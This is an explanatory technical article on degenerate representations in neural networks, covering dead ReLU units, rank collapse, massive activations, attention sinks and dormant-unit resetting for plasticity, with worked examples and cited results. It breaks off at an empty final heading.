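# Diagnosing degenerate internal representations in neural networks: dead units, rank collapse and massive activations

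## What makes an internal representation degenerate?

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers that the next layer takes as its input, and these intermediate numbers are the network's internal representation of what it is processing, such as a sentence or an image. Researchers examine them to find out what a network has learned and how it reaches its answers. This is easiest when the information is spread over many of the numbers, but often it isn't. Some numbers stay at zero whatever the input. In some layers every input produces nearly the same pattern, and in others a handful of values are thousands of times larger than the rest and dominate any average over the layer. "Degenerate" is a loose word for a representation that carries far less information than its size would allow, or one that a few extreme values dominate.

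A representation can look degenerate without being damaged, even though the word suggests damage. Large language models cannot work without some of their strangest-looking values.

### Units and activation functions

The smallest part is the unit, or neuron. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, the activation function, to the result x. The output is a single number called the unit's activation. The classic activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. Training adjusts weights by following gradients (the rate at which the error changes as a weight changes), and ReLU's gradient is also zero for negative sums. A unit whose sum is negative on every input therefore always outputs zero and receives no gradient that would change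 its own weights. *IGLU* (2026), a paper on a newer activation function, calls this by its common name, the "dying ReLU" problem.

Many later networks use smooth functions instead of ReLU. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, proposed GELU(x) = xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The sigmoid linear unit, SiLU, replaces Φ(x) with the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). For an input of −1, ReLU gives 0, GELU about −0.16 and SiLU about −0.27; for −3 the values are 0, −0.004 and −0.14. Smooth units therefore hardly ever output exactly zero, although GELU's output and gradient both become negligible for very negative inputs. A dead unit is one that outputs zero on every input of a stated reference set, so the test is exact for ReLU but requires a chosen tolerance for GELU or SiLU.

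### Hidden states, normalisation and attention

Most of the evidence on these conditions in language models comes from transformers, the architecture those models use. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each one. The vector has a fixed number of coordinates, usually a few thousand, called channels or dimensions. A token's hidden state is the vector the network holds for it at a given layer.

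The blocks of a transformer do not overwrite hidden states. Each block adds its output to what is already there, and the running sum is known as the residual stream. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write out the common "pre-norm" arrangement, as the Llama family of models uses it. If H is the matrix whose rows are the hidden states of all tokens, then block i computes

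$$H_{i+1} = H_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(H_i))$$

where F is by turns an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. The units sit inside the feed-forward block: it expands the hidden state into a wider layer, typically three or four times as wide, applies the activation function there, and projects the result back down. Because everything is added, a large value that one block writes into the stream stays there until another block cancels it.

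Each block reads a normalised copy of the stream. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, introduced the version that Llama uses. For a hidden state h with d channels,

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)_j = g_j\,\frac{h_j}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} h_k^2}$$

where g is a learned gain for each channel. (The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean.) Multiplying h by ten changes nothing in the output, so a block sees only the relative sizes of the channels. Take h = (1, −1, 2, 0.5) with all gains equal to 1. The root mean square is 1.25 and the output is (0.8, −0.8, 1.6, 0.4). Now replace the last value with 1,000. The root mean square rises to about 500, and the output becomes (0.002, −0.002, 0.004, 2.0). The first three channels are still intact in the residual stream, but the block that reads the normalised copy receives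 almost nothing of them. Two quite different tokens that share the same giant value will look nearly identical to that block. Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed this in Llama 2 7B, where the hidden states of such tokens had cosine similarities close to 1.0, the value for two vectors that point the same way.

An attention block consists of several heads. Each head multiplies the normalised hidden states by learned matrices to give every token a query, a key and a value vector. The score s between token t and token j is the dot product of t's query and j's key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension, and the softmax function turns the scores into weights:

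$$a_{tj} = \frac{e^{s_{tj}}}{\sum_{k \le t} e^{s_{tk}}}$$

The head's output for token t is the average of the value vectors under these weights. The sum stops at t because a token in this kind of language model can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself. The weights are positive and always add up to one. If all four available tokens score −10, each gets a weight of a quarter, the same as if all four had scored +10. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) calls this a forced choice because softmax must distribute the full weight even when no token is relevant.

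### Where each condition appears

Suppose a toy transformer with four channels processes "The cat sat down". Stacking one layer's hidden states as rows gives a representation matrix.

| Token | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.3 | −0.2 | 9.1 | 2500 |
| cat | −0.5 | 0.4 | 8.7 | 0.2 |
| sat | 0.1 | 0.6 | 9.4 | −0.3 |
| down | 0.4 | −0.1 | 8.9 | 0.1 |

The 2500 is a massive activation, a single cell at one token and one channel whose value is orders of magnitude above the typical one. The figure is invented, but *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar value of 2,622 in a hidden-state matrix of LLaMA2-7B whose median magnitude was 0.2. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values in such a matrix were massive.

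Channel 3 is an outlier dimension, a column whose values are all large. Definitions of outlier dimensions vary and select different columns. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, require the channel's median over 50,000 text fragments to rank among the top 1% of absolute values in the layer. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, instead require a variance at least five times the average. Channel 3 is large but hardly varies, so a ranking by variance would put it far behind channel 4, where a single cell accounts for all the variance. In real models, outlier dimensions and massive activations can occur in different channels. Using a third definition, based on how often a channel exceeds a fixed magnitude, Sun, Chen and colleagues identified 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B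 and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations.

A dead unit does not show up in this table because the table holds the residual stream, and units are inside the feed-forward block. Detecting one requires a second matrix of that block's activations, with a column for each unit. Over the four tokens, the activations might be (0.8, 0, 0, 0.3) for unit A, (0, 0, 0, 0) for unit B and (0, 1.3, 0.2, 0) for unit C. Some zeros are normal under ReLU. Only unit B is zero on every token, but four tokens are far too few to call it dead.

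Rank collapse is a property of the rows taken together. If the hidden states of the four tokens were (1, 2, −1, 3), (2, 4, −2, 6), (0.5, 1, −0.5, 1.5) and (3, 6, −3, 9), every row would point in the same direction and differ only in length, and RMSNorm would remove that difference. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, proved that stacks of attention layers alone tend towards a stricter form of collapse, in which all rows become identical. Every attention output is a weighted average of the same value vectors, and repeated averaging pulls the rows together. The proof covers networks without feed-forward blocks or residual connections, and residual connections strongly counteract the collapse.

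The fifth condition, the attention sink, needs the matrix of attention weights. Each row shows how one token distributes its weight.

| Attending token | The | cat | sat | down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| sat | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0 |
| down | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

"The" carries little information about cats or sitting, yet its column holds nearly all the attention weight. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) describes such tokens as places where the model puts unneeded attention. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* by Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) describes the heavy column as a "vertical" attention pattern. A token can receive a large attention weight and still contribute little to the output. In LLaMA3-8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token had a far larger hidden state than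 the others but much smaller keys and values, so its large weight multiplied a small vector. Massive activations and sinks often fall on the same token, as they do in these two tables, but they are separate conditions. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models in which the extreme values mostly disappeared and the sinks remained.

### Rank and singular values

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions that its rows span. For example, if two tokens with two channels each give the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), the rank is one because the second row is twice the first. Changing the second row to (1, −1) makes the rank two.

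Exact rank is unreliable for measured data because a small change in the values can raise it. If the first matrix becomes (1, 1) and (2, 2.1), its rank is two, though the rows are still almost parallel. Singular values show how close the rows are to parallel. The first singular value is the largest extent of the rows along any direction, where extent is the square root of the sum of the rows' squared projections onto that direction. The second is the largest extent along any direction at right angles to the first, and so on through the remaining channels. For rows (1, 1) and (2, 2), the best direction is the diagonal, the squared projections sum to 2 + 8, and the singular values are √10 ≈ 3.16 and 0. For (1, 1) and (2, 2.1), they are about 3.23 and 0.03. For (1, 1) and (1, −1), both are 1.41 because the rows extend equally along both directions. The number of nonzero singular values is the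 rank, and their relative sizes show how evenly a layer uses its directions.

Adding a massive activation to the evenly spread matrix changes its rows to (1000, 1) and (1, −1), and its singular values to about 1,000 and 1. Judged by the ratio of its singular values, this matrix is closer to rank one than the matrix with two almost parallel rows, even though the second token's hidden state has not changed. Effective rank, which summarizes the singular values or their squares in one number, is sensitive to massive activations for the same reason.

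### Inert, constant but necessary, or content-bearing

Activity that looks degenerate may have no effect, may be a constant that later computation depends on, or may carry information in an unusual form. A condition's place in these matrices isn't enough to tell which of these is true.

Dead units are the clearest case of activity that does nothing. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) recorded which feed-forward units became active in the OPT family of language models, which use ReLU. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70% of the units were never active over more than 20 million tokens of varied text. A unit at zero adds nothing to the residual stream, so these units were inert on that text. They may not be inert on other text, and Voita and colleagues allow that some could respond to patterns too rare to occur in their sample.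 In the same half of the network as the dead units, they also found live units that respond only to a few specific tokens, including one that responds to variants of the word "weather". That unit would count as dead in a sample that never mentions the weather. An interpreter can leave a unit out of the explanation if it is known to be inert, but leaving it out only because the sample failed to activate it risks omitting something real.

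Massive activations can be nearly constant across inputs and still be necessary. Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero at the layer where they first appear. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 5.47 to infinity, and average accuracy on five sets of test questions fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values did no harm. When they instead set the four activations to their averages over 100 other sequences, perplexity stayed at 5.47 and accuracy was 68.94%. The values barely vary between inputs (the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141), so they don't represent a concept in the text, but the network depends on them much as a linear formula depends on its constant term.

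Rudman and colleagues give an example of useful content in an unusual form. They fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify sentences as positive or negative, took the single channel with the highest variance, and searched for the best cut-off on it. Classifying with that channel alone gave 91.69% accuracy, compared with 91.77% for the full model. Several earlier papers had recommended removing high-variance channels to tidy up the representation, but here that would remove a channel that is almost sufficient by itself for the task. The experiment shows that the label can be read from the channel, but not that the model relies on it there. The result also does not hold for every model. In BERT, the same procedure gave 77.58% accuracy, compared with 91.86% for the full model.

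Even the same condition can play different roles in different models. Macocco and colleagues zeroed the outlier dimensions in the last layer of eight language models. In pythia-12b, zeroing 36 of the 5,120 channels lowered next-word accuracy from 43.0% to 34.3%, while zeroing 36 random channels made almost no difference. With only the 36 outlier channels left, the model predicted 195 distinct tokens instead of 7,504, and it predicted "the" far more often than any other. These channels evidently push the model towards frequent words. In opt-13b, the outlier dimensions are far more extreme, averaging 29 standard deviations above the mean against about 10 in pythia-12b, but zeroing them lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, apparently because their contributions to the output cancel. It is unclear how much of the loss in pythia-12b comes from removing a constant and how much from removing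 content. The values of many of these channels track the frequency of the predicted word, which suggests content, but setting a channel to zero removes its average as well as its variation.

Small activations need to be interpreted as carefully as large ones. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) reports that sink tokens have key vectors of near-zero length, which a filter on magnitude would discard. Zeroing only the strongest dimension of those keys sharply reduced the attention the sinks received. The value vectors at the same tokens are also small, and they add a shared bias to every token's output.

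## When is a unit dead, and when is it only rarely used?

A ReLU unit can die in a single training step. Take a unit with one input x, which always lies between 0 and 1, a weight w of 1 and a bias b of 0.2. Its sum, x + 0.2, is positive for every input, so the unit is always active. For one training example with error L, the gradients for the unit's output y, its weight and its bias are related by

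$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,\mathbf{1}[wx+b>0]\;x, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial y}\,\mathbf{1}[wx+b>0]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose an example with x = 0 produces an unusually large ∂L/∂y of 15. The weight does not move because x is zero. The bias has a gradient of 15, and with a learning rate of 0.1 it falls by 1.5, from 0.2 to −1.3. The sum now runs from −1.3 at x = 0 to −0.3 at x = 1. The bracketed term is zero for every possible input, so both gradients stay at zero however wrong the network's output is. Weight decay, which shrinks parameters by a fixed fraction at each step, doesn't help either, since multiplying w and b by 0.99 leaves the sign of the sum unchanged.

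With a learning rate of 0.01, the same example would have moved the bias only to 0.05, and the unit would still be active everywhere. With a learning rate of 0.05, the bias would have moved to −0.55. The unit would then be silent for x below 0.55, but larger inputs would still produce gradients that could move the bias back.

Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues (2024), in *Maxwell's Demon at Work*, compare the edge of the active region to a one-way door. Each training step uses a small random batch of examples, so the gradient fluctuates and can push a live unit over the edge. Once the unit is across, the fluctuations stop, so they can't push it back. They tested this in small networks trained on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. Updates using only the random part of the batch gradient killed about as many units as ordinary training did. Gaussian noise, which also moves the weights of dead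 units, killed far fewer. In ResNet-18, an image classifier, dead units appeared suddenly early in training and only a small portion recovered. Higher learning rates and smaller batches increased the share that died.

The effect of the learning rate is less regular in a transformer. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained six-layer language models with 32,768 ReLU units per layer and counted a unit as used if it was nonzero anywhere in a batch of 8,192 tokens. Raising the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.003 lowered the share of units in use at the end of training from 77.2% to 69.7%, but raising it further to 0.005 left the share at 69.9%. In the third layer, the share rose from 55.8% at 0.001 to 76.4% at 0.005. In the main run, very few units switched off during the first 8,000 steps, when the learning rate was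 highest, but many did afterwards. Wild and Anderson conclude that units drop out as the model settles on its features, rather than by accident. The timing is evidence against large weight updates as the main cause, but it doesn't show what the main cause is.

### Dead at initialisation

Some networks are dead before training starts. Initial weights are random, and for any given input a unit's sum is as likely to be negative as positive. In a layer of n units, all n sums are negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The layer then outputs only zeros, and in a plain stack of layers nothing about that input gets any further. Rister and Rubin (2020), in *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks*, use this to bound P(n, k), the probability that a network with k layers of n units is alive, meaning that at least one input still reaches the end:

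$$\left(1-\frac{1}{2^{n}}\right)^{k} \le P(n,k) \le \left(1-\frac{1}{2^{n(n+1)}}\right)^{k-1}$$

The lower bound is the probability that none of the k layers outputs all zeros for one particular input. The upper bound holds because every layer after the first receives only zeros and positive numbers, so such a layer outputs zero for any input if all its n² weights and n biases are negative. For a network of 50 layers, the bounds are as follows.

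| Units per layer | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00006% | 46% |
| 4 | 4.0% | 99.995% |
| 8 | 82% | almost 100% |
| 16 | 99.9% | almost 100% |

The bounds are far apart for narrow networks, but the lower one is the better estimate. Rister and Rubin simulated networks up to 256 layers deep, and the share that were alive approached the lower bound as depth grew. At a fixed width, both bounds go to zero with depth, so a deep enough network is almost certain to start dead. A fairly small increase in width makes this unlikely. Solving the lower bound for the width n gives n = −log₂(1 − p^(1/k)), where k is the number of layers and p is the target probability of starting alive. For a 99% chance of starting alive, 14 units per layer are enough with 100 layers, and 17 with 1,000. The bounds assume weights drawn independently from a distribution symmetric around zero. *The effect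 of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU* (2020) notes that an asymmetric distribution can prevent dead starts.

Transformers are thousands of units wide, and their residual connections carry the hidden state past a dead block, so this kind of total failure is not a practical concern for them. Individual units can still output zero from the start of training. In Wild and Anderson's main model, 3.0% of the first layer's units and 12.5% of the last layer's did so throughout the first training batch.

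In that model, depth also had opposite effects before and after training. By the end of training, the first layer used only 13.2% of its units, because 83.8% had switched off during training, while the last layer used 95.6%. Douglas and Yu (2018), in *Why ReLU Units Sometimes Die*, found a different pattern in trained image classifiers. In layers without skip (residual) connections, units were generally active less than half the time, and activity tended to fall from the input towards the output.

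### How a silent unit can revive

Gradients cannot change a dead unit's weights, but its input can still change. Suppose x in the example above is the output of an earlier layer, and further training stretches its range from [0, 1] to [0, 2]. Then x − 1.3 is positive for every x above 1.3, so the unit is active again on those inputs and receives gradients from them. If x is raw data, training cannot change its range, and the unit stays dead.

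Revival was very uneven across the layers of Wild and Anderson's model. In the last layer, 12.2% of all units were silent in the first batch and in use by the end, compared with 0.05% in the first layer. This may be because more layers change beneath the last layer than beneath the first, although even a transformer's first feed-forward block sits above token embeddings and an attention block that keep changing during training. Wild and Anderson also consider whether later layers have more use for extra units.

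### What silence in a sample establishes

Outside a toy example, nobody can check a unit on every possible input. A claim that it is dead is really an inference from a sample. Suppose the unit is active on a fraction p of all inputs. The probability that it stays silent on N independent inputs is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

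If a unit never fires on N inputs, the 95% upper bound on its firing rate is 3/N, because a unit with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of never firing on them. For 10 million tokens, the bound is 3 in 10 million, so the unit could still fire about 300 times in every billion tokens. The same arithmetic applies to "dead" latents in sparse autoencoders, which are models that rewrite hidden states as sums of learned directions.

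The 3/N bound applies to one unit chosen in advance, but studies usually count thousands at once. If 10,000 units all fired at a rate of exactly 3/N, about 500 would be silent in the sample by chance. A bound that holds for all 10,000 simultaneously with 95% confidence is ln(10,000/0.05)/N, or about 12/N.

A more serious problem is that tokens are not independent. The word "wind" may appear many times in a document about sailing and never in most other documents. Suppose the 10 million tokens come from 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and a unit is active 20 times in one document out of every 5,000. Its rate is 4 per million tokens, 13 times the bound. If tokens were independent, it would be active about 40 times in the sample and would almost certainly be detected. But those 40 activations are expected to come from only two documents, and the chance that the sample contains no such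 document is about 13.5%. It is therefore safer to use the number of documents as N. If the unit is never active in 10,000 documents, the bound on the share of documents that activate it is 3 in 10,000. This bound holds only for the kind of documents sampled, so a sample without computer code can't rule out that the unit responds to code.

Whether a unit fires can also depend on position in the text. Voita and colleagues found units in the OPT models that are active only at the first few positions of a text. If a researcher cuts 10 million tokens into sequences of 2,048, a unit active only at the first position has fewer than 4,900 chances to fire.

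One way to judge a count of dead units is to see how it changes as the sample grows. Wild and Anderson measured the share of units that were active at least once at each of three sample sizes.

| Layer | One token | Sequence of 512 tokens | Batch of 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4.1% | 12.2% | 13.3% |
| Third | 7.1% | 58.8% | 71.0% |
| Fifth | 2.6% | 50.7% | 86.1% |
| Last | 3.0% | 58.0% | 95.6% |

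Half of the units in the fifth layer look dead in a single sequence, but most of them fire elsewhere in the batch, and presumably still more would fire in a larger sample. In the first layer, hardly any more units fire with sixteen times as much text, so its silent units are much more likely to be dead. Even there, 8,192 tokens are too few to rule out that a silent unit fires on one token in 2,700.

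### Dead units in OPT

The best-known count of dead units in large language models is still by Voita and colleagues. They found that in some layers of the largest OPT model, over 70% of units were zero on every token they tested. Their text included encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems, forum posts, court opinions, medical abstracts and code, some of it from held-out portions of OPT's training data. All the dead units were in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. The layers with the most dead units were also the ones where live units fired least often.

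Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers deal mainly with shallow patterns such as particular words. These are few enough for a wide layer to have single units for some of them, whereas the second half of the network has to represent far more concepts than it has units. This would fit their suggestion that some silent units respond to very rare patterns. The 3/N bound allows for such units. For 20 million tokens it is 1.5 in 10 million, and OPT's training data had 180 billion tokens, so a unit active at that rate could have been active about 27,000 times during training, which is probably enough for it to have learned something.

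The 350-million-parameter model had no dead units. It uses ReLU like the other OPT models, but it applies normalisation after each attention and feed-forward block, while they apply it before. Voita and colleagues think this difference may be why it has none.

### Removing the silent units

Wild and Anderson tested whether the model needed its silent units. At step 50,000 of a million-step training run, they identified the units that were silent in the current batch, about 30% of the total, and held them at zero for the rest of the run. Accuracy from then on was statistically indistinguishable from that of a run without this masking. When they masked the same share of units at random instead, performance collapsed.

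The result is stronger evidence than a count of inactive units because it measures the effect of removing them. Some of the masked units must fire occasionally but did not fire in the sample of 8,192 tokens, and training could evidently do without those too. But the model kept learning after the removal, so other units had plenty of time to take over the work of the masked ones. Average accuracy also might not visibly change if the model lost a unit that helps on one token in a million.

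Units that go unused at the end of training still seem to have been useful at the beginning. Wild and Anderson trained a new model from scratch, giving each layer only as many units as the original model had ended up using. The new model performed substantially worse and left a similar share of its units unused. The first layer used 7,455 of 32,768 units (23%) in the original model and 1,364 of 7,455 (18%) in the new one. Perhaps a layer can use only a certain fraction of its randomly initialized units.

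### Units that never output exactly zero

None of these counts carries over directly to current language models, because most of them no longer use ReLU. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely used design is SwiGLU, which appears in Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral. A SwiGLU unit computes two weighted sums of its input, a gate g and an "up" value u, and outputs

$$s = \mathrm{SiLU}(g)\cdot u$$

GeGLU is the same but uses GELU instead of SiLU. The output is exactly zero only if g or u is zero, which almost never happens, so counting zeros would find almost no dead units in these models. The sign of g doesn't reliably show whether a unit is active either, because the output also depends on u. When g = −3, SiLU gives −0.14, so the output is negligible if u is 0.01 but −1.4 if u is 10. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes a unit in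 which a negative gate output is an essential part of the mechanism, in contexts where the word "again" is weakly present.

Instead of checking whether an activation is exactly zero, researchers usually check whether it is below a threshold. *Practical activation sparsity for quantized LLMs on personal devices* (2025) describes a method that uses about 20,000 tokens of text to set a threshold for each weight matrix, then treats every activation below it as zero. This removes 40–50% of the activations with little loss of accuracy. But the result applies to activations on particular tokens, and a unit that falls below the threshold on one token may be far above it on the next.

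Judging whether a unit is dead requires summarizing its activity over many tokens. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues require the activation to stay within a small margin of zero, such as 0.01, on the whole training set. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) averages the absolute value of s over the tokens of each prompt. Dormancy scores, common in research on networks that stop learning, divide a unit's average by its layer's average. Averages tend to miss rare but strong activity. A unit that outputs 20 on one token in 10,000 and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.002, while a unit that outputs 0.01 on every token has a higher mean, so it makes sense to record the maximum as well.

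Raw activations also have no fixed scale. Multiplying a unit's "up" weights by ten and dividing its output weights by ten makes every activation ten times larger but doesn't change what the unit adds to the residual stream. Under a fixed threshold, the unit could count as dead in one version and alive in the other. Multiplying the activation by the length of the unit's output weight vector gives the same value in both versions.

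*Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) combines activation size with a measure of how much a unit can still learn. It studies Muon, an optimiser that adjusts each weight update so that all its singular values are equal. Each row of the update belongs to one unit, and when there are more units than input channels, equal singular values do not guarantee rows of equal size. With three units and two channels, for example, the update could have rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0). Both singular values are 1, but the third unit's weights don't change. A unit with small gradients can therefore keep receiving small updates, so it contributes little and its gradients stay small. Unlike the death of a ReLU unit, this doesn't require an activation function with a flat region.

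To look for such units in published models, Dewulf and colleagues froze the weights and accumulated gradients over 1,000 steps. They counted a unit as dead if its row in the equalised update had a squared length below 1% of the average, for both the gate and the "up" weights, and its typical activation was below 5% of the layer's median. In Rnj-1, a GeGLU model with 8.3 billion parameters, 5,633 of 524,288 units (about 1%) met these criteria on a set of educational web pages, nearly all of them in the first ten layers. Laguna-XS.2 routes each token through a few of many small feed-forward blocks, but its first layer is an ordinary dense block, in which 28.6% of the 8,192 units counted as dead.

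Of the units in Rnj-1 that met the criteria on web pages, 99.8% also met them on three other datasets, which included code and mathematics. They are therefore unlikely to specialise in one kind of text, although they may still respond to rare patterns within each kind. Dewulf and colleagues call the results preliminary. They chose the thresholds because these worked on their own models, and they did not test whether removing the units from Rnj-1 or Laguna-XS.2 changed anything. In later layers of Rnj-1, they also found units with small updates but large activations, so a weak learning signal alone is not evidence that a unit is inert. Both models were trained with Muon, and the counts may be quite different with other optimisers.

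## Do inactive units stop a network from learning?

Wild and Anderson held about 30% of a language model's units at zero without lowering its accuracy, but the model kept training on the same kind of text. Other networks have to learn while their data or targets change, and many get steadily worse at it. In this decline, called loss of plasticity, a network trained on earlier tasks learns a new task less well than a freshly initialised copy would. Forgetting is a different problem, in which performance on the old tasks falls. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abbas, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports that agents cycling through a sequence of Atari games lost the ability to learn good strategies. It notes that earlier papers call the same phenomenon "capacity loss", "primacy bias" or "implicit under-parameterization".

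*Activation by Interval-wise Dropout* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of plasticity loss. A network that loses trainability can no longer reduce its error on new training data. A network that loses generalisability may still fit the training data, but it performs less well on unseen data. Inactive units are a plausible cause of lost trainability because a dead ReLU unit receives no gradient, but their link to generalisation is less obvious.

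### The dormancy score

The best-known evidence on inactive units and plasticity comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mainly studied DQN, an agent whose network estimates how much future reward each action in an Atari game will bring. The training targets depend partly on the network's own estimates, so they move as it learns. For unit i in a layer of H units, they define the dormancy score

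$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_k(x)|}$$

where h_i(x) is the unit's activation on input x and the averages run over a batch of inputs. The scores in a layer average 1 (the paper says that they sum to 1, which doesn't fit the formula). A unit is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold τ. With τ = 0, a dormant ReLU unit is one that is silent on the whole batch.

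At that strict threshold, the share of dormant units rose steadily as DQN trained. To find out why, Sokar and colleagues trained an image classifier on 10,000 small photographs. With fixed labels, the number of dormant units fell over time. When they shuffled the labels every 20 passes through the data, the number jumped at each shuffle. Agents that learned from a fixed recording of game play also accumulated dormant units, unless the targets were fixed too. Changing targets seem to matter more than changing inputs. Most dormant units stayed dormant, and removing them during training did not change the agent's performance.

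A unit's score, unless it is zero, depends on the other units in its layer. Suppose all 100 units of a layer have a mean absolute activation of 1, so each scores 1. If one unit then rises to 1,000, the layer's average becomes 10.99 and the other 99 units score about 0.09. At a threshold of 0.1 they all count as dormant, although their activations have not changed. The opposite error occurs if all 100 units fade from 1 to 0.001, because every score is still 1 and no unit counts as dormant. A threshold of 0.025 makes the first error rarer, since the large unit would have to reach about 3,900, but it does not prevent the second.

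### Resetting dormant units

Sokar and colleagues proposed a remedy called ReDo, for "recycling dormant neurons". At regular intervals, every 1,000 updates in the Atari experiments, it gives each dormant unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero. Resetting a completely inactive unit doesn't change the network's output, and with a small dormancy threshold the output changes only slightly. They used a threshold of 0.1 in most of these experiments.

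They tested ReDo on 17 Atari games while varying the replay ratio, the number of gradient updates per step of play. More updates should let an agent learn more from the same experience. But when they raised the ratio from its default of 0.25 to as much as 2, ordinary DQN developed more dormant units and its performance collapsed. With ReDo, performance improved. Resetting random units or the most active ones, rather than dormant ones, caused a collapse. In SAC, an agent for controlling simulated bodies, ReDo did not improve performance at the usual network size. On one task with layers half as wide, the average return was 4,472 with ReDo and 3,964 without it, but the runs varied too much for this difference to be strong evidence of a benefit.

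ReDo's benefit doesn't seem to come simply from giving the agent more active units. Doubling or quadrupling the width of DQN's layers left the percentage of dormant units about the same, so the wider networks had roughly two or four times as many active units. Yet they performed far worse than a default-width network with ReDo. Perhaps ReDo helps because it supplies new units, which may be easier to train than units already trained on old targets.

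Sokar and colleagues also trained a network that already had many dormant units to imitate a better agent. Its performance got worse during training, while a freshly initialised network kept improving. This demonstrates loss of plasticity, but the two networks differed in all their weights, so we can't conclude from this experiment that the dormant units were responsible.

### Measuring gradients instead of activations

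A unit's activation is only indirect evidence of whether it can still learn. In *Measure gradients, not activations! Enhancing neuronal activity in deep reinforcement learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) keep the form of the dormancy score but replace the mean absolute activation with the mean size of the unit's gradient. They call this measure GraMa. ReGraMa, a version of ReDo, uses it to choose which units to reset.

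In a plain ReLU network, a unit that outputs zero on every input has a dormancy score of zero. Its gradient score is also zero if the score uses the gradient at the unit's weighted sum, as the paper's proof does. The paper's definition instead uses the gradient at the unit's output, which can be nonzero. In the dying-unit example above, the error could still have a gradient of 15 with respect to the output y after the unit dies, but none of that gradient would reach the weights.

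An active unit can also have no gradient. ReDo itself creates such units. A newly reset unit may fire often, but its outgoing weights are zero, so its incoming weights receive no gradient until an update changes the outgoing ones. In practice, resetting units by either measure improved accuracy by a similar amount on a plain ReLU classifier that had to learn a new category of image every 15 passes through the data.

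With other activation functions, the measures can rank units in opposite orders. Tanh, for example, squeezes a unit's sum into the range from −1 to 1. A tanh unit whose sum is close to 4 on every input outputs about 0.999 with a slope of 0.0013, so it looks highly active but hardly learns. A unit with sums near 0.01 outputs almost nothing but has a slope close to 1. Liu and colleagues also point to normalisation layers, which rescale activations, and to residual connections, where a value measured after two branches merge doesn't show what each branch contributed.

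They compared resetting methods on BRO-net, an agent with residual connections and LayerNorm, which controlled simulated humanoids and dogs. One of the methods was continual backpropagation, by Dohare and colleagues, which gradually replaces the units with the lowest utility (the size of a unit's activation multiplied by the size of its outgoing weights). The scores below are relative to the same agent without resets.

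| Task | ReGraMa | ReDo | Continual backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid stand | 1.21 | 1.17 | 1.18 |
| Humanoid run | 1.16 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Dog stand | 1.12 | 0.92 | 1.06 |
| Dog walk | 1.08 | 0.94 | 1.09 |

ReDo did worse than no resets on three of the four tasks, and ReGraMa did better on all four. ReGraMa's advantage over continual backpropagation is much less certain, since each figure averages only three runs and the standard deviations range from 0.02 to 0.12. When Liu and colleagues replaced ReLU with tanh in SAC, ReGraMa again did better than ReDo, but the share of units with low gradients kept growing during training. This share therefore isn't a reliable guide to performance either.

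A unit may have a small gradient because it cannot learn or because it has little left to learn. Some units in Rnj-1 are strongly active despite their small updates, and resetting such units could destroy something useful. Liu and colleagues checked this for one task by removing low-gradient units from BRO-net during training. The agent lost little performance, and less than when they removed units with low activations.

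### Units that fire too often

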